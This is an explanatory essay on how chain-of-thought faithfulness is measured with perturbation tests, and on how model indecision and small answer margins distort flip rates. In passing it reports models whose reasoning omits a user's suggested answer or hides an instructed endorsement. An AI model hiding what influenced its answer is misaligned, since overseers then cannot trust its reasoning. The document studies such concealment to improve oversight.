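# Telling indecision from faithfulness in perturbation tests of model explanations

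## What do perturbation tests of explanations measure?

Large language models can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they give a final answer. This often improves the answers, and because the text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, some researchers hope to oversee AI systems by reading it. That only works if the text matches the process that produced the answer. Perturbation tests are a common way to check this. The tester changes something, for instance by cutting the reasoning short, putting an error into it or editing the question, and checks whether the answer changes.

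An answer can change for more than one reason, though. Suppose a word problem states that 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a television, and that 24% of those owners have at least four sets. The question is what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. Two models reason their way to the right choice, 7.2%. A tester then inserts a false step into each model's reasoning, stating that 24% of *all* Huhulians have at least four sets. Both models switch to 24%, which is also one of the choices. Model X switched because it used the false step in its reasoning. Model Y was undecided between 7.2% and 24% from the start, and would have switched about half the time if the tester had run it again without the edit. A test that records only the switch gives both models the same score.

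The two models are imaginary, but the word problem comes from AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the problem in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to illustrate a set of tests that researchers still run. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted four of these tests in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, while noting that the field has not yet settled how to measure faithfulness.

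### Faithfulness and dependence

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness: an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the model's reasons. If those reasons are convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is worse off than with no reasons at all.

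They also warned against asking people to grade faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Testers use edits because they have no known correct explanation to compare against. Finally, they wanted faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined search will nearly always find an input where it fails, whereas a proof that it never fails would have to cover an enormous number of inputs.

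*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer causally depend on the written reasoning, so it applies only when the reasoning comes before the answer. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, though it may still be accurate.

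Here, dependence means the degree to which what the written reasoning says causes the answer. Dependence and accuracy can each occur without the other. Suppose a model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 internally before writing anything, and then writes out the same multiplication. The text describes the process correctly, but deleting it would not change the answer. A model's answer could also depend heavily on its text through a pattern in the word choice that no human reader would notice, in which case the text would explain very little. Siegel and colleagues gave both kinds of case as reasons to measure the two properties separately, and added that as models become more powerful, they may solve more tasks without writing anything down. Jia and Mu (2026) made the same distinction in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Their experiments concern only whether the CoT constrains the answer, and they made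 no claim about whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

### Six tests on one question

Lanham and colleagues worked with a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a helpful assistant. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and, after each chain, asked for the single most likely answer. The four-sentence chain for the Huhulian question restates the 30%, gives 24% as the share of those people who have at least four sets, multiplies the two to get 7.2%, and names choice (D).

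In the simplest test, the model answers the question twice, once with reasoning and once without being allowed to write any. The second answer is called its no-CoT answer. If the no-CoT answer is also (D), the four sentences of reasoning may have been unnecessary. Lanham and colleagues used this comparison in place of their other tests when they later studied models of different sizes, because it takes less compute.

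Truncation, which they called early answering, tests the points between those two extremes. The tester gives the model none of its chain, then one sentence, then two, and so on, and asks for an answer each time. The first sentence of the Huhulian chain adds no information to the question. If the model answers (D) after that sentence, the multiplication came too late to affect the answer.

The tester adds a mistake by having a language model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, then discards everything after that sentence and lets the original model continue. In the published example, the error changes 24% to 20%. The model then calculates that 20% of 30% is 6%, finds no such option, and chooses (C), 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues presented this as a case of the model choosing the option closest to its result, but 6% is closer to 7.2%, the original answer. So even in this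 example, the inserted error does not lead by arithmetic to the answer that the test records as a change. The usual measure, the flip rate, is the share of items whose final answer changes after an edit, whatever it changes to. A stricter measure, the follows-edit rate, would count only the runs whose answer is the one the edited reasoning implies.

Other teams have varied the test. Resck and colleagues swapped a single word for its opposite and mostly measured how far the probability of the original answer fell, which detects shifts too small to change the answer. Jia and Mu sorted the continuations by whether the model followed the error to a wrong answer, openly corrected it, or continued correctly without mentioning it. The last two count as recovery, because the model reaches its original answer despite the error.

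Paraphrasing is the one test here in which a changed answer counts against the explanation. It checks whether a model's phrasing carries useful information that a human reader would miss. A second model, which does not see the question, rewrites the opening of the chain of thought (for example, "three in ten Huhulians have a television"), and the original model completes it. The second model rewrites only the opening because chains usually end by naming the answer, so a full paraphrase would give it away. If the phrasing carries no hidden information, accuracy should stay about the same, as it did on almost every task Lanham and colleagues tried.

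A paraphrase needs checking before it is used as a control edit, even though it looks like a natural one. A control edit is a change of similar size to the one under study that should not affect the answer. The paraphrases that Resck and colleagues generated changed the answer twice as often as the mistakes they inserted, so they stopped treating the paraphrases as harmless and counted them as damage.

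In the filler-token test, the tester replaces the whole chain with a row of dots. A long chain gives a model more computation before it answers, and that extra computation may improve the answer regardless of what the text says. If so, dots should help too. Lanham and colleagues tried rows of every length up to that of the longest chain sampled for the question and found no gain in accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the eight tasks, possibly because the model had rarely been trained on such text.

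All of these tests except the with-and-without comparison edit the reasoning. The remaining test edits the question and then reads the explanation. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the input until the prediction changed, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned them. For the Huhulian question, a tester might write "wealthy Huhulians" and find that the answer changes to (B) but the explanation doesn't mention wealth. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, asked a 72-billion-parameter model whether a text about a man sweeping the ground near a building implied that he was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to the text leaving the matter open. With the building described as "greyish", it gave a 93.8% probability to yes, and its explanation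 cited the sweeping. A similar test inserts a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably (B), and checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

Some newer tests leave the text alone and make the model unlearn the knowledge stated in a reasoning step. They have a similar problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that surveys the field, reports that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content can also change the scores substantially.

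Each test's results are interpreted differently. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a blog post that accompanied the 2023 work, explains most of these interpretations.

| Test | Standard reading if the answer changes | Standard reading if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| With and without CoT | The reasoning made a difference | The model may not have needed the reasoning |
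| Truncation | The missing steps mattered | The answer was settled before those steps |
| Adding mistakes | The model was not ignoring its reasoning | The reasoning may be a rationalisation |
| Paraphrasing | The phrasing may carry hidden information | The phrasing was not doing the work |
| Filler tokens | The content of the reasoning mattered | Unwritten computation may explain the answer |
| Editing the question | The edit mattered, so the explanation should mention it | No verdict |

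### The 2023 results

To summarize the truncation results in a single number, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the chain it had received. They then measured the area between this curve and the line at 100%, called the area over the curve (AOC). A model that gives its original answer at every truncation point scores 0. Higher scores mean that the model needed more of the chain to reach that answer.

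Suppose that with zero, one, two, three and four sentences of a four-sentence chain, a model gives its original answer 40%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the time. The shortfalls are 60, 60, 40, 10 and 0 points. Averaging neighbouring shortfalls and giving each interval a quarter of the width yields an AOC of 0.35. This trapezoidal sum is the method that Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, described in the companion paper. Chains differ in length, so Lanham and colleagues computed an area A for each length L and weighted it by w, the share of chains with that length:

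AOC = Σ w(L) × A(L)

They did the same for added mistakes, with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis. The companion paper instead pooled chains of all lengths, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
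| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The truncation score for AQuA is 22 times the score for ARC Easy. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks with the lowest scores, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The two tests rank the tasks almost identically.

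Lanham and colleagues were surprised by how little the scores had to do with the benefit of reasoning. On LogiQA the CoT added about one point of accuracy, yet LogiQA came second on both tests. They concluded that a CoT may be faithful even where it does not help.

The column for accuracy without CoT shows that, except on TruthfulQA, the less accurate the model was without reasoning, the higher its truncation score. On AQuA it got 28% right without reasoning, where blind guessing among five choices would get 20%. Lanham and colleagues suggested that a model relies more on its reasoning when it cannot do a task unaided, as Model X does. The numbers also fit Model Y. A model that picks at random between two choices whenever it has less than its full chain would match its original answer half the time at every cut. On a four-sentence chain, the arithmetic above gives it an AOC of 0.44, exactly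 the AQuA score. This does not show that the model was guessing on AQuA, where reasoning raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the AOC alone could not have ruled that out.

### What passing a test proves

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary CoT with a method that splits a question into subquestions and answers each in a separate context. Corrupting a step changed 9.6% of answers under ordinary CoT and 33.6% under the splitting method. Following the standard inference, they took the difference as evidence that the splitting method yields more faithful reasoning. The splitting method was also less accurate, at 81.8% compared with 86.0% for ordinary CoT.

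Even if all of those changes reflect dependence, the reasoning may not be faithful. In the same paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that accuracy under ordinary CoT dropped by 21.3 points when a user suggested a wrong answer, yet none of the reasoning they examined mentioned the suggestion. Such reasoning could pass every truncation test. If the suggestion shapes the steps and the steps determine the answer, cutting the steps changes the answer, but the reader never learns about the suggestion. Passing is therefore at most a necessary condition of causal faithfulness. It is not necessary for explanatory faithfulness, since a model that works out the answer first and then accurately describes how it did so will fail. Lanham and colleagues accepted both points. They meant each test to rule out one way of being unfaithful, and they did not know whether their list was complete.

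Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, wanted to drop the word "faithfulness". They argued that the tests compare a model's outputs with one another and so measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When they ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests. They also objected to the mistake test because it relies on the assumption that the model needs its CoT. A model that keeps its answer may be attending to the question instead.

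Siegel and colleagues replied that if an edit to the input shifts a model's output distribution, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on the edited part in that context. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep running the tests. But Model Y's answer could have changed without a shift in its distribution, which may have been split evenly between two answers both before and after the edit, with only the sampled answer differing. Even when the distribution does shift, the intended change may not be the cause, because every edit also alters the wording, and models react to wording.

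There is no agreed name for what is wrong with Model Y. Resck and colleagues write about low confidence, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, write about general prompt sensitivity, and others prefer uncertainty. The term here is indecisiveness, meaning that the model's margins are so small that minor disturbances or repeated sampling change its answer. A margin is the gap in log-odds between the chosen answer and its closest rival. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), "decisiveness" instead refers to how firm an answer sounds. The 2024 paper reports that, without special instructions, models sounded firm however unsure they were. Model Y could state 7.2% firmly and still have small margins.

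## Why does an unsure model change its answer more often?

Suppose a tester runs Model Y on the Huhulian question twice without editing it. On each run, Model Y has a 60% chance of answering 7.2% and a 40% chance of answering 24%. Both runs give 7.2% with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and both give 24% with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The two answers differ in the remaining 48% of cases. A model with a 95/5 split between the same answers gives two different answers only 9.5% of the time.

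This flip rate without any edit is the noise floor. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

noise floor = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The noise floor is zero for a model that always gives the same answer. With five choices, as in AQuA, it can reach 80%.

If an edit changes the answer probabilities from p to q, the flip rate becomes 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) uses this more general formula. If an edit reverses Model Y's preference from 60/40 to 40/60, the flip rate only rises from 48% to 52%. The same reversal in the 95/5 model raises it from 9.5% to 90.5%. An edit that makes Model Y surer of its original answer, at 90/10, lowers its flip rate to 42%, which is below its noise floor of 48%.

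Researchers who study confidence use similar changes in a model's answers to measure it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* estimates a model's confidence by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and counting how many do not contradict the first. One of the confidence signals in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) is how stable a model's answers are when the problem is reworded. In a faithfulness test, the same changes would count as dependence on whatever the tester had edited.

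The tester can lower the noise floor by sampling less. If the original answer is the model's most likely one and only the second run is random, the floor is 40% for the 60/40 model and 5% for the 95/5 model. Greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next token, should lower the floor to zero, but often doesn't, because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their operations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, with a common 16-bit number format, over 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a set of maths problems diverged at some point when the same greedy run used different system configurations. With 32 bits, only 2.2% diverged. These figures are not flip rates, since two solutions can diverge in wording and still reach the same answer, but flips under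 greedy decoding have the same cause, which is that a rounding error decides between two almost equally likely tokens.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably from run to run in all four models they tested, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The amount of numerical noise was about the same in every model. They inferred that this noise affects some models' output more because those models have more probabilities in the sensitive range or write longer answers.

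### Two models with equal dependence

An answer with a small margin is easy to change even without sampling noise. With two possible answers, the margin, in log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A 60/40 split has a margin of about 0.4, and a 95/5 split has a margin of about 3.

Suppose that a targeted edit, such as a false step in the reasoning, lowers the log-odds of the original answer by d because of what the step states. The edit also alters the wording, which moves the log-odds up or down at random with a standard deviation of s. The answer flips if the total drop is larger than the margin m. If the random part follows a normal distribution, then

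flip probability = Φ((d − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose two models both have d = 1 and s = 1, but one has a margin of 0.5 and the other a margin of 3. A false step moves both by the same amount, so they depend on their reasoning equally. The control edit has the same random effect but no content that should matter, so its d is 0.

| | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 3 |
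|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, targeted edit (d = 1) | 69% | 2% |
| Flip rate, control edit (d = 0) | 31% | 0.1% |
| Difference | 38 points | 2 points |

A tester who looked only at the raw flip rates, 69% and 2%, would conclude that the indecisive model relies on its reasoning far more. Subtracting the control rate removes the flips that any edit would have caused, but still leaves 38 points against 2. In both models the targeted edit flips more answers than the control does, so the content of the false step has an effect. But subtracting the control doesn't make the two models' rates comparable, and neither does subtracting a baseline measured by paraphrasing or resampling.

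Dividing by the control doesn't help either. The targeted edit flips 2.2 times as many answers as the control in the indecisive model and 17 times as many in the decisive one, so the ranking reverses. The tester can recover the right answer here by converting each flip rate back to a z-score with the inverse of Φ and then subtracting, which gives exactly 1 for both models. But this works only if the disturbances are normal and the tester can accurately estimate a flip rate of 0.1%. That is one flip in about 740 runs, so a tester with a few hundred questions would probably see none.

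A real benchmark contains questions with many different margins. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out the flip rate for this case while studying what happens to a model's choice of next token when engineers compress the model. If shifts are small, equally likely in both directions and unrelated to the margin, then

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (average size of a shift) / 2

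where ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, meaning the fraction of choices that are almost tied, per unit of log-odds. The division by two is there because only shifts towards the rival answer can cause a flip. Felicio checked the assumption about direction, and a median of 50.4% of the shifts at fragile positions went towards the rival.

A control edit roughly fits these assumptions. A targeted edit does not, since d pushes in one direction, but its flip rate is still proportional to ρ(0) as long as the shifts are small. So a model with four times as many nearly tied questions will have about four times the flip rate under either kind of edit, and the difference between the two rates will also be about four times as large.

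Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* that flips come from small margins. They altered 3,360 French questions by removing apostrophes, removing accents or adding typing errors, then compared six models' choices on the original and altered versions. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin, measured as a difference in probability. Between 63% and 97% of the changes from right to wrong fell in the lowest-margin group, depending on the model and the amount of editing, compared with the 25% expected if margins were irrelevant. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, changed its answer on 11.5% of questions under the heavier edits, compared with 5.4% for Gemma-3-27B. The models wrote no reasoning in this experiment, so none of these flips could reflect dependence on a CoT.

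Accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model changes its answer. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making edits that preserve meaning, reports that one type of edit left accuracy on ARC Challenge almost unchanged in every model tested. Around fifty answers per model changed, but about as many became right as became wrong.

### Measuring probabilities instead of flips

Resck and colleagues mostly measured how much the original answer's probability fell. This removes the randomness of sampling but not the effect of the margin.

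Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of the original answer by 2. If the answer started at a probability of 0.60, it falls 43 points to 0.17. If it started at 0.99, it falls only 6 points to 0.93. For small shifts, the change in a probability p is roughly the change in log-odds times p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 0.60 and 0.01 at 0.99.

More elaborate comparisons of probabilities can have the same problem. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is 0.47 for the fall from 0.60 and 0.04 for the fall from 0.99. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) used KL divergence in one of their scores to measure how much the answer distribution changed when the model could no longer see the prompt and had only its CoT. In a model trained to repair code, whose answers were nearly certain, the score depended strongly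 on how certain the answer was, but the direction of the relationship was inconsistent. They concluded that certainty was confounding the score.

Jia and colleagues also scored how much a model's answers changed when it could not see its CoT. The score should be higher for a model that uses its CoT. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet the DeepSeek model had the higher score. They attributed this to a bias in the score but did not identify its source. The difference in certainty could plausibly be the source, but they did not show this.

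Measuring the effect of a perturbation in log-odds avoids the compression of probabilities near 0 and 1. However, this requires access to the model's probabilities, and a unit of log-odds may not mean the same thing in two different models.

### Models that never flip

Indecision makes a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. Some weak models have the opposite problem. A model that answered (A) to every multiple-choice question, regardless of the question or the reasoning, would have a noise floor of zero, a flip rate of zero under every edit, and a truncation score of zero. A strong model that worked out every answer before writing anything would get the same scores.

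For a model this extreme, the tester would be right that the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, but wrong to assume that the model didn't need it. If the model has a milder preference for one letter, the tester can miss a real dependence on the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning favours (A) by 0.5 units of log-odds and its preference for the letter A adds 4 more, giving a margin of 4.5. With d = s = 1, a false step flips the answer about 0.02% of the time, although it moves the log-odds as much as in the earlier examples. Some researchers normalise for letter preference for this reason.

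Weakness can raise or lower a model's flip rate, depending on whether the model wavers between answers or sticks to one for a bad reason. Yu and colleagues found that weak models can be very decisive. Gemma-3-4B got 62% of the unedited questions right, but on 25% of all questions it gave a wrong answer at least 80% probability. The much more accurate Qwen3-32B did so on 3%. A tester therefore can't infer the size of a model's margins from its low accuracy.

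### Where the margin model is too simple

The margin model treats the margin as fixed before the edit, but with a CoT, the margin grows as the model writes. A model may give two approaches similar probabilities at the first sentence, then put almost all its probability on one answer once it has written down the multiplication.

Suppose that 60% of a model's chains lead to the answer 7.2%, the other 40% lead to the answer 24%, and each finished chain fully determines the answer. If the tester keeps a chain and asks for the answer again, the noise floor is zero. If the model writes a new chain each time, the floor is 48%. The formulas in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* give both figures. When a source of variation is held constant, the tester squares the answer probabilities for each of its values and then averages the squares. When it varies, the tester averages the probabilities before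 squaring them. A truncation test keeps the sentences before the cut, so its noise floor comes from asking again with those sentences in place. In the mistake test, the model writes a new continuation after the edit, so its baseline needs new continuations from the same point.

The disturbances may also be correlated across questions. If the model that writes the edits tends to lengthen sentences, and longer text makes the tested model favour "none of these", then the margins on many questions shift together, and adding more questions won't average out the effect.

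The value of s also differs between models. Yu and colleagues measured how far the margin of the correct answer fell on questions that went from right to wrong under the heavier edits. The average fall was between 0.9 and 1.5 in the three Qwen3 models and between 3.4 and 3.8 in the three Gemma-3 models, so a margin of 3 may be safe in one model but fragile in another. Part of this gap is a difference in units, because the Gemma models give more extreme probabilities than their accuracy justifies. Dividing each figure by the correction factor that Yu and colleagues fitted for that model gives falls of about 1.0 to 1.2 for Qwen3 and 1.6 to 1.8 for Gemma-3.

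When there are more than two possible answers, a third can overtake the leading one. Felicio found that as compression grew harsher, these flips became more frequent than a model of two competing answers predicts.

The most important simplification in the margin model is that d does not depend on m. A model may have a large margin because it has already solved the problem without its CoT, and a false step could then actually affect it less. The margin model does not rule this out. It shows that two models can depend equally on their CoT and still have very different flip rates, so comparing their dependence requires evidence beyond the flip rates.

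### A measure on which unsure answers look less faithful

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) presents a measure of unfaithfulness that relates to uncertainty in the opposite way from a flip test. First, a separate language model reads a finished chain and lists, for each step and for the final answer, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to derive it. The paper calls this set the semantic support. In the Huhulian chain, the answer's support is just the multiplication, because a reader who has 7.2% can pick choice (D) without the earlier sentences.

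They then compute the tested model's probabilities for the answer in three contexts: the question with the whole chain, the question with only the support, and the question alone. D₁ is the KL divergence between the whole-chain and support-only probabilities. It measures how much the answer depends on steps that it shouldn't need. D₂ is the divergence between the support-only and question-only probabilities, and it measures how much the answer depends on the steps that justify it. The answer's unfaithfulness is

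D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose the model gives the answer 7.2% a probability of 0.95 with the whole chain, 0.90 with only the multiplication, and 0.40 with no reasoning, and that one other answer gets the remaining probability in each case. Then D₁ is 0.017, D₂ is 0.55, and the unfaithfulness is about 3%. The global version of the measure sums D₁ and D₂ over the answer and every step of the chain before dividing.

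To check the measure, Liu and colleagues told a 30-billion-parameter model that an expert had endorsed its earlier answer, and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. Answer-level unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on a set of maths problems, and also rose on the other two datasets. The measure therefore responds to an influence that the model conceals.

They also compared unfaithfulness with the entropy of the answer, which measures how spread out the probabilities are (0.67 for a 60/40 split, 0.20 for 95/5). At the answer level, less certain answers scored as less faithful on every dataset, with Spearman rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across four models. The global measure showed no clear link with the entropy of the answer, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.24. For individual steps, the correlation between a step's unfaithfulness and its own entropy weakened as the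 steps got further from the answer, and it became negative in several models. Neither version of the measure was consistently related to whether the answer was correct.

A flip test would make the same unsure answers look more faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), like the 2023 tests, counts an unchanged answer against the reasoning, and an indecisive model is sensitive to almost any edit. The measure from Liu and colleagues instead penalizes sensitivity to the removal of steps outside the support. Those steps shouldn't matter to the answer, so removing them is close to a control edit. An indecisive model will shift more when they are removed, even if it made no particular use of their content.

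Some of the correlation may come from the probability scale alone. The same shift in log-odds gives a KL divergence about 11 times larger at a probability of 0.60 than at 0.99, so D₁ will tend to be larger for uncertain answers whatever the model does with its reasoning. The results for the two components fit this explanation. Correlations with answer entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.88 for D₁, but from −0.03 to 0.42 for D₂, which does not use the whole-chain probabilities. These results would also fit a real tendency for unsure models to draw on irrelevant parts of their reasoning, and correlations cannot separate the two explanations.

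## Does comparing answers with and without reasoning measure faithfulness or accuracy?

Lanham and colleagues compared answers with and without a CoT, the simplest of their tests, to find out whether models of some sizes reason more faithfully than others. They tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on the same eight multiple-choice tasks as before. They recorded how often each model gave the same answer both ways, and took a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

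They expected larger models to do worse, since a model that can already answer a question has less use for its CoT. The results above 13 billion parameters fit this expectation. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest one did. But the smallest models also tended to keep their answers, so the same-answer rate falls and then rises with model size. It is lowest at 13 billion parameters on every task except AQuA and LogiQA.

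Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models could not yet use a CoT, which added little or no accuracy. They concluded that "only models of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task. Anyone who needs faithful explanations, such as for a medical decision, might therefore have to choose a weaker model than the best available.

They also tried addition problems, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. As they had predicted, the same-answer rate rose with model size and was higher on easier sums. The rate did not first fall among the smaller models, so the left arm of the V was missing. That may mean little, because they had to leave out the two smallest models, which did not reliably answer with a whole number. The answer format may also explain the difference. A weak model can give matching answers to a multiple-choice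 question by picking (A) both times, but if it gets a long sum wrong twice, it will rarely arrive at the same wrong number.

### The 2024 replication

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tried to reproduce the V-shaped pattern with models that anyone can download. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), six Pythia models tuned on human preferences (70 million to 2.8 billion), and FLAN-T5 with its larger relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion). They kept the eight benchmarks and, as far as the models allowed, the prompts. These models and those from 2023 are now old, so neither set of results is a guide to which model to use today, but researchers still use the measure.

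The initial results resembled earlier findings. The smallest Pythia models almost always gave the same answer with and without a CoT, and the rate dropped steeply at around a billion parameters, where Bentham and colleagues placed the lowest point of a V-shaped curve. In Llama 2 the rate mostly rose with size, so any such low point would be below 7 billion parameters. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend. The appendix figures for three FLAN-T5 sizes are also identical on ARC Easy, which looks like an error, so that family is weak evidence either way.

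For the addition task, Bentham and colleagues generated 2,000 problems of each kind. They reported results only for Llama 2 because they could not reliably extract answers from the smaller models in the other families. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most on both two-digit and three-digit sums. If the best size depended on difficulty, it should have been larger for the harder sums. But they acknowledged that three model sizes are too few to locate a turning point.

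Their main suspicion concerned the small models, which might be matching their own answers only because they favoured one letter. To correct for this, they asked each question again without a CoT, with the options shuffled, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. With U as the same-answer rate,

U = share of questions with the same answer with and without CoT

N = share of questions with the same letter before and after shuffling, both without CoT

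normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

After this correction, the left arm of Pythia's V mostly flattened out, while larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful. Across models and benchmarks, accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the original measure (R² = 0.025) but most of the variation in the normalised one (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues advised against using changed answers to measure faithfulness.

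They also shuffled the options between the two runs, so that a preference for one letter could no longer produce a match. The link with accuracy was then even closer, with an R² of 0.862. Their appendix gives the figures for ARC Easy.

| Model | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) | Same answer, options in the same order (%) | Same answer, options reordered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
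| Pythia 70M | 26 | 26 | 99 | 25 |
| Pythia 160M | 29 | 29 | 99 | 23 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 25 | 84 | 26 |
| Pythia 1B | 28 | 23 | 34 | 23 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 26 | 24 | 31 | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29 | 26 | 31 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85 | 84 | 84 | 75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 93 | 91 | 91 | 89 |

Every Pythia model's accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing, with or without a CoT, so better use of reasoning is unlikely to explain the fall from 99% to 31%. The larger models had stopped repeating one letter and begun to vary their guesses, which counts as a large gain in faithfulness under the 2023 interpretation. When the options are reordered, all six models match their own answers about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing.

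The rise on the right side of Pythia's V-shaped curve is also doubtful. In the runs that kept the options in the same order, the same-answer rate rose between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters on only one of the eight benchmarks, and only by about three points.

This does not prove that a preference for one letter produced the V-shaped pattern in 2023. Bentham and colleagues could not test the models used then because they were not public. The low point at 13 billion parameters may also have been partly real, since on four of the eight tasks the model that changed its answers most also gained the most accuracy from a CoT.

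### Working through the normalisation

Some of the 0.74 correlation may follow from how the score is defined, which would make it less damning than it looks. If every question has four options, the right answer is equally likely to be under any letter, and the shuffle is random, we can easily work out the normalised scores of five imaginary models.

| Without CoT | With CoT | Accuracy with CoT | U | N | U / N |
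|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | Always says A | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses | Guesses | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right | Always right | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Guesses | Always right | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always says A | Always right | 100% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

The model that is right both with and without a CoT has an N of 0.25, because the right answer keeps its letter in a quarter of shuffles. Its score is therefore 4, so the normalised measure is not a proportion. The correction does what Bentham and colleagues wanted, since the model that always says A no longer looks worse than the guesser. But it also gives the accurate model a far higher score than either, even though the CoT makes no difference for any of the three.

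Models between these extremes follow the same pattern. Suppose a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, with or without a CoT. Its accuracy and its same-answer rate are both k + (1 − k)/4, and N is always 0.25, so its normalised score is four times its accuracy. If it always answers A instead of picking at random, the score is 1 / (1.25 − accuracy), which also rises from 1 to 4 as k goes from 0 to 1, so in both cases accuracy alone determines the score.

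Choosing a different divisor would not remove the link between accuracy and matching answers. If a question has one right answer and the model gets it right both with and without reasoning, its two answers must match.

But the link can fail when a model relies heavily on its CoT. The last two models in the table are right only when they reason, so they depend completely on their reasoning, yet both score low despite perfect accuracy. Their scores also differ (1 and 0.25) only because, without a CoT, one guesses and the other answers A. The correction therefore removes the effect of letter preference when comparing weak models but introduces it when comparing models that use their reasoning.

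How much of the 0.74 comes from the definition therefore depends on how often the CoT made a difference in the data, and mostly it didn't. In the runs with the options in the same order, Llama 2's accuracy with and without a CoT differed by less than four points in 15 of the 24 combinations of size and benchmark. Pythia's never differed by more than six points. In the table of results, Llama 2's same-answer rate on ARC Easy is nearly equal to its accuracy. Bentham and colleagues' plots also show that when the options change order, larger models repeat the answer more often and the letter less often, so U tends to rise with ability while N falls.

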